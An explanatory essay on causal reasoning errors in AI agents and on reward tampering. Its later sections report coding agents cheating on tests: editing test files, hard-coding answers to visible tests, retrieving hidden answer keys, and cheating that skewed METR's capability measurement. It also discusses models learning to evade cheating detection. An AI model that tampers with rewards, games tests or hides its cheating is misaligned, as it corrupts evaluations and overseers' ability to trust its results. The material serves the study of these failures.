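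In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are interventions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have usually checked, so a name in the training text is good evidence of authorship, and the model continues as if someone had checked its guess.

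The error disappears if the agent can see whatever the expert's choice depended on, because it then learns nothing more from the choice. The error is also small when later observations reveal the hidden fact. Otherwise, more recordings of the same kind don't help. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts for itself, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then shows it what it should have done. They leave open how to do this from recordings alone.

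Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert in the second stage of training. They first trained a small model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches always had the same correct setting. The correct setting of the other five varied, and only the experts knew it. The model learned to predict success after its own guesses. When the researchers retrained it on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, it stopped predicting successes that didn't come, and their measure of the delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Retraining didn't give the model the code, so its success rate at opening the lock hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%.

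An agent's own choice can sometimes be evidence. If two copies of the same program face the same decision in separate rooms, each copy's choice is evidence about the other's, because the program is a common cause of both. Treating an action as an intervention assumes that the choice is independent of the hidden fact, and that assumption is false for the copies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions and use them as evidence about similar agents. The dog's button press isn't evidence of this kind, because nothing that makes the dog press the button also makes the pressure high.

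### Language models and their earlier mistakes

Experiments on recent language models have found effects that resemble self-delusion, although none isolates it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model had to add a new word's number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong.

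The more inserted errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate after a long error-free history, but they too became less accurate as the errors increased. The inserted errors carried no information about the next sum, but in ordinary text, a series of mistakes is evidence that the writer is careless and will make more. A model that continues the text in the most likely way will therefore make more mistakes, which fits Ortega and colleagues' account if the hidden fact is how reliable the writer is. The results would look much the same if the models were simply copying a pattern.

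The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues got a less reassuring result in *Contextual Drag* (2026), when they asked 11 reasoning models to check one or two wrong solutions before solving a problem themselves. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution reduced the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 89% to 88%. The newest models in the study date from late 2025.

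The two findings are compatible, because a model can ignore its old answers in the running-total task, whereas Cheng and colleagues told the models to read the wrong solutions. Most of these solutions came from other models, so the drop in accuracy isn't specific to a model's own outputs. Misjudging evidence can't fully explain the drop either, because accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong, and in a number puzzle the new answers kept a structure similar to that of the wrong solution.

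This matters for agents that store notes and read them weeks later. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record where an agent's information came from, recommends keeping each stored item linked to its source. Like a mark beside the replaced readings in a register, the link lets a later reader discount an entry that began as the agent's own guess. But Cheng and colleagues' experiment with labelled solutions suggests that a model may not make full use of such labels.

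### Learning from someone else's records

An agent can make the same mistake before it has acted, if it learns from records of someone who saw more than it does. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a program learning to drive from recordings that show the dashboard. A hazard makes the driver brake, and braking turns on an indicator light. The program may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

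Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) built a version of this problem from the video game Pong in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A skilled player tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. The learner watches recordings of this player in which a mask hides the opponent, so central shots look better than they are. Standard DQN never learned to play well from these recordings. It also failed when it practised directly in the masked game, so the mask caused part of the difficulty, but the recordings made its learning worse.

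Their remedy is to assume the worst about whatever the records can't show. Suppose that the player hits to the centre in 30% of the situations that look alike to the learner, and scores with 90% of those shots. A naive learner values the central shot at 0.9. But nobody knows how it would have done in the other 70% of situations, so the guaranteed value is only

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.27

If the player hits to the side in the remaining 70% and scores with 60% of those shots, the side shot has a guaranteed value of 0.42 and is the safer choice. Li and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole games and consistently beat standard DQN on twelve Atari games with hidden information. The method makes the learner cautious, so it may reject a good action because the records contain too few examples of it.

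More records of the same kind wouldn't remove the need for such caution. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) proves this for language-model agents that operate several connected tools, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems. If something hidden affected both the recorded actions and their outcomes, even the best possible predictor of the records will generally have an extra error when the agent chooses its own actions. In the barometer example, a dog that predicts sun with probability 0.82 after pressing the button, when the true probability is 0.5, adds 0.32², or about 0.10, to its mean squared error. Observing more natural readings will only make its estimate of 0.82 more precise.

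Song and Cai also prove that the error can grow, shrink or cancel as it passes from one tool to the next. Their system records the results of the agent's actions and uses them to work out which tools affect which. In their tests this improved planning, most clearly where one tool's state determined which actions were possible in another. The method only works if the agent has tried the relevant action and can see the result. For example, a dog that has never pressed the button can't learn from experience that pressing it is useless.

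## AI systems that can set their own scores

Developers reward many AI systems according to a measurement instead of the goal it is meant to track. For example, a developer can't easily observe whether a program is correct, so she rewards a coding system for passing tests. The system can earn the reward by writing a correct program, but it may also be able to earn it by changing the tests.

### Incentives in a causal graph

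A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also shows what an agent decides and what it tries to maximise. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are the quantities whose expected sum it maximises, and chance nodes are all the other variables. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides, while all other arrows show causal influence.

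Their example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat to become as fit as possible. The right amount depends on her physical activity, which the program can't observe, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker:

activity → step count → calorie recommendation → fitness

activity → fitness

activity → dirty gym clothes

The recommendation is the decision node and fitness is the utility node. An agent has an incentive to control a variable X if being able to set X, in addition to making its usual decision, would raise the highest expected utility it can achieve. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows still leads from X to a utility node after removing any arrows that bring useless information to the decision.

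Activity affects fitness, so the program would gain from making the person exercise more. The step count affects fitness only through the recommendation, so the program could gain from a more accurate count, for example after a firmware update, but not from one that is merely higher. The gym clothes don't affect fitness, so dirtying them achieves nothing, but looking at them could still help because they are evidence of exercise.

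Suppose the developers can't observe fitness either, so they reward the program for the step count. The count becomes the utility node, and anything that raises it increases the reward, including shaking the tracker. A program that can only recommend calories has this incentive but can't shake the tracker. Tampering requires both the ability, which is a chain of arrows from the decision to the reading that bypasses the goal, and the incentive, which is a chain from the reading to the utility.

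To remove a system's incentive to manipulate its score, it can be enough to cut off either its influence on the outcome or its reward, without cutting off both at once. Suppose a system is rewarded for correct predictions, and people act on what it predicts. If it forecasts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the forecast true. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy by Stuart Armstrong, which tosses a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer, and the system's reward is zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on whether it was right. The system's answer can then influence the world only when it earns no reward.

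### Tampering with a reward function or its inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use these diagrams to study agents that learn from rewards. They distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind. The observed reward corresponds to the reading and the intended reward to the goal.

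A reward function, usually a computer program, calculates the observed reward from information about the world. An agent can therefore tamper with either the function or that information.

In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The actual reward function has two parameters, each +1 or −1, which set how much a diamond and a rock are worth. They start out reversed, so the agent earns rewards for rocks. If the agent visits a user on the grid, the user corrects both parameters. The agent can also flip either parameter by standing on a particular tile.

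Another version of the grid lets the agent tamper with the input. The reward function receives only the four tiles that the agent sees, and counts the diamonds in that view of the goal area. By visiting a certain tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a small picture to its camera lens.

With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, the rewards at each step after the agent has finished are:

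| What the agent does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both parameters to +1 and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Fills its view of the goal area with four fake diamonds | 4 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the observed reward has a reason to choose the third row in the original grid and the fourth in the version with fake diamonds. In the diagram, the action affects the reward through the parameters or the camera, as well as through the diamonds.

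Everitt and colleagues point out that identifying tampering requires first saying which part of the world counts as the reward function and how the designers assumed the agent would treat it, because the rewards and movements alone don't settle the question. They also distinguish tampering from gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly designed reward function without changing the function or its inputs. A coding system that edits a test is tampering, because it changes the reward function. One that writes a program to recognise the test's inputs and return the expected answers is gaming in their sense, because it leaves the test intact. Both count as tampering in the wider sense used for thermometers and school marks, since neither improves the program.

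### Removing the path from action to reading

Most of the remedies that Everitt and colleagues examine remove a chain of arrows:

| Remedy | Chain it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent judges future outcomes by its present reward function | Action → later reward function → reward | It may protect a faulty reward function from correction |
| The agent also plans as if it will keep its present reward function | Action → later reward function → later actions → reward | It doesn't prepare for corrections or guard against accidental changes |
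| The agent treats the user's preferences as a hidden fact and learns about them | Action → reward function → reward | It may misinterpret the user, or press her too hard for information |
| The agent uses the reward function that a fixed, safe policy would have led to | Action → actual reward function → reward | It may ignore a genuine correction |
| The reward depends on the agent's beliefs, not directly on what it observes | Action → camera → observation → reward | The reward function may misread the beliefs |

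The grid shows how the first two differ. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function gains nothing by flipping the parameters, because that doesn't change what its plans are worth under that function. But the function initially rewards rocks, and the agent can predict that it would stop collecting them if the user corrected it, so it avoids her, as in the second row of the table of rewards. An agent that plans as if no correction will ever affect its later actions has no reason to avoid her. In the example, it meets her, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

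Rewarding the agent for what it believes about the grid, rather than what it observes, discourages it from faking diamonds because it knows that it taped them to the lens. It sees four diamonds but doesn't believe the grid contains that many. For this to help, the designers need a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

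Another remedy bases the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The agent can still tamper with the camera, but the history includes what it did, so the reward function can be designed to give it nothing for tampering. If some fixed behaviour reliably does the task, there is a reward function that rewards only that behaviour. Everitt and colleagues concede that this is of little practical use, since anyone who could write that reward function could program the behaviour directly.

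They acknowledge other limits. Several of the proofs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if, for example, other people can read the reward function and respond to it. Missing arrows can rule out an incentive, but a chain of arrows shows only that one is possible. A perfectly protected reward function may also reward the wrong thing. In 2021, these principles still had to be turned into practical training methods.

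### Coding agents and their tests

Everitt and colleagues thought in 2021 that existing agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. Gao, Schulman and Hilton took a similar view a year later, when they studied how language models exploit errors in a learned reward. They didn't expect their models to actively manipulate the proxy, because the models weren't powerful enough.

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, can now set their own scores. An appendix to *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies their behaviour on software repair tasks. Some agents write code that fits only the visible tests. Others choose a repair by reasoning about how the grader works instead of looking for the fault. Some look up the published solution, and some change the test files despite instructions not to.

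How often this happens depends on what one counts, and over which attempts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) divides the number of confirmed cheats by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests. Dividing by all attempts would make a weak model look honest, since a model that fails every test would have a cheating rate of zero. Suppose one model passes in 100 of 1,000 attempts and cheats in 50 of those, while another passes in 800 and cheats in 80:

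| | Cheats as a share of all attempts | Cheats as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5% | 50% |
| Stronger model | 8% | 10% |

If someone accepts every program that passes, half of the programs she accepts from the weaker model are fake, as the last column shows. This happens for the same reason that a few forged readings can make up most of the highest readings.

Researchers also use hidden tests, much as the Chicago schools used a retest. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to the core of an operating system. The agents work against visible tests that each check one feature, and the "reward hacking gap" is how much better they do on those tests than on hidden ones. A gap can come from cheating, such as writing a program that stores the answers to the visible tests in a table. It can also come from a program whose features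 each work alone but fail together, which an agent can produce without cheating if it focuses too narrowly on individual features.

For this reason, *Countdown-Code* uses a monitor to decide whether a solution is a cheat, rather than counting every solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. The monitor examines the solution together with both sets of tests. The resulting cheating rates depend on the monitor's judgement, but they exclude ordinary bugs. The researchers use this measure to compare a model before training, after training on examples, and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

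*EvilGenie* (2025) found cheating by all three commercial coding agents it examined, even on its 145 clearly specified problems and without counting solutions that only used rough shortcuts. On nine ambiguous problems, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more often. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less, but a capable model has less need to cheat on problems it can solve. The researchers couldn't rule out that the same models might still cheat on harder tasks.

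More recent figures come from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. These rates cover many kinds of shortcuts, including copying a competitor's work and finding a hidden answer key, so they don't measure how often models alter tests. They also come from the benchmark's own tasks, and rates in everyday use could be very different.

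Simple instructions can lower cheating rates. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructing a model to do its own work, or not to look up answers, sometimes manages the problem effectively. A single cheating rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on the instructions as well as the model.

### Three ways to count a cheated run

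In June 2026 cheating made it almost impossible to measure the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested it on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model obtained hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

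METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures. In terms of the logarithm of task length, the curve can be written as

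P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

A cheated run has a score, but the score no longer shows whether the model can do the task. METR tried three ways of handling such runs:

| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
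|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

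This is a partial intervention on a capability score, which is meant to measure what the model can do within the rules. By cheating, the model has replaced some of the recorded results that make up the score. Each way of treating those results depends on a different assumption about what would have happened if the model had not cheated.

Take ten runs on tasks of one length. Suppose the model succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Let q be the chance that it would have succeeded in a cheated run if it had worked honestly. Its honest success rate is then

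(3 + 4q) / 10

Counting cheats as failures sets q to 0 and gives 30%, while counting them as successes sets q to 1 and gives 70%. Discarding them leaves three successes in six runs, or 50%, which is correct only if q is 0.5.

Discarding the cheated runs assumes that they were no harder for the model than other runs of the same length. That would be true if the corrupted runs had been picked at random, as with the marked thermometers, but here the model chose them. If it tends to cheat when honest work is going badly, q is below 50%. If q is 10%, the true success rate is 34%, and discarding the cheated runs overstates it by 16 points.

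Counting every cheat as a failure may not give a cautious estimate either. It understates the model's ability if the model cheats on tasks it could have done, but any cheat that METR misses still counts as a success. Counting cheats as successes makes sense for testing whether the model can get past a grader by any means, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can write the software. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the same tasks would estimate q more directly.

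Moderate changes in the success rate can produce large changes in the horizon. Solving the logistic formula for h gives

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b)

where p is the success rate at length t. If the ten runs were all on 16-hour tasks, the horizons would be:

| Treatment | Success rate | Horizon if b = 1 | Horizon if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30% | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| Discard | 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
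| Count as successes | 70% | 37 hours | 87 hours |

The horizon moves further when the curve is flatter. METR's actual calculation fits both the horizon h and the slope b to tasks of many lengths, so how cheats are counted can change the slope as well. Counting cheats on the longest tasks as successes flattens the curve, so it reaches 50% only at lengths far beyond any task in the set.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. All of them depend on how well it detected cheating and how it counted the cheating it found. Discarding the cheated runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, and even the 11.3-hour estimate has an interval that extends well past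 that limit.

METR therefore judged the model's ability from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. This evidence suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. The benchmark scores serve the same purpose as the second test in the school examples, but only if the model didn't cheat on them too. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

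METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to evade detection. Mazeika raises the same concern about training. A measured cheating rate counts only detected cheating, so training that punishes detected cheating can lower the rate by making a model more honest or by making its cheating harder to find.

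### Newer time horizons

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, later reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are well above that 2 to 30 minute range, so this correction probably wouldn't bring them much closer together.

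METR published a larger update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks can extend the range over which the measurements are reliable, but someone must still decide how to count a run in which the model cheated.

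In one of the open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. Because researchers set these scores, a model would have to raise them by designing a better evaluation, or one that only looks better, rather than by editing a test file.
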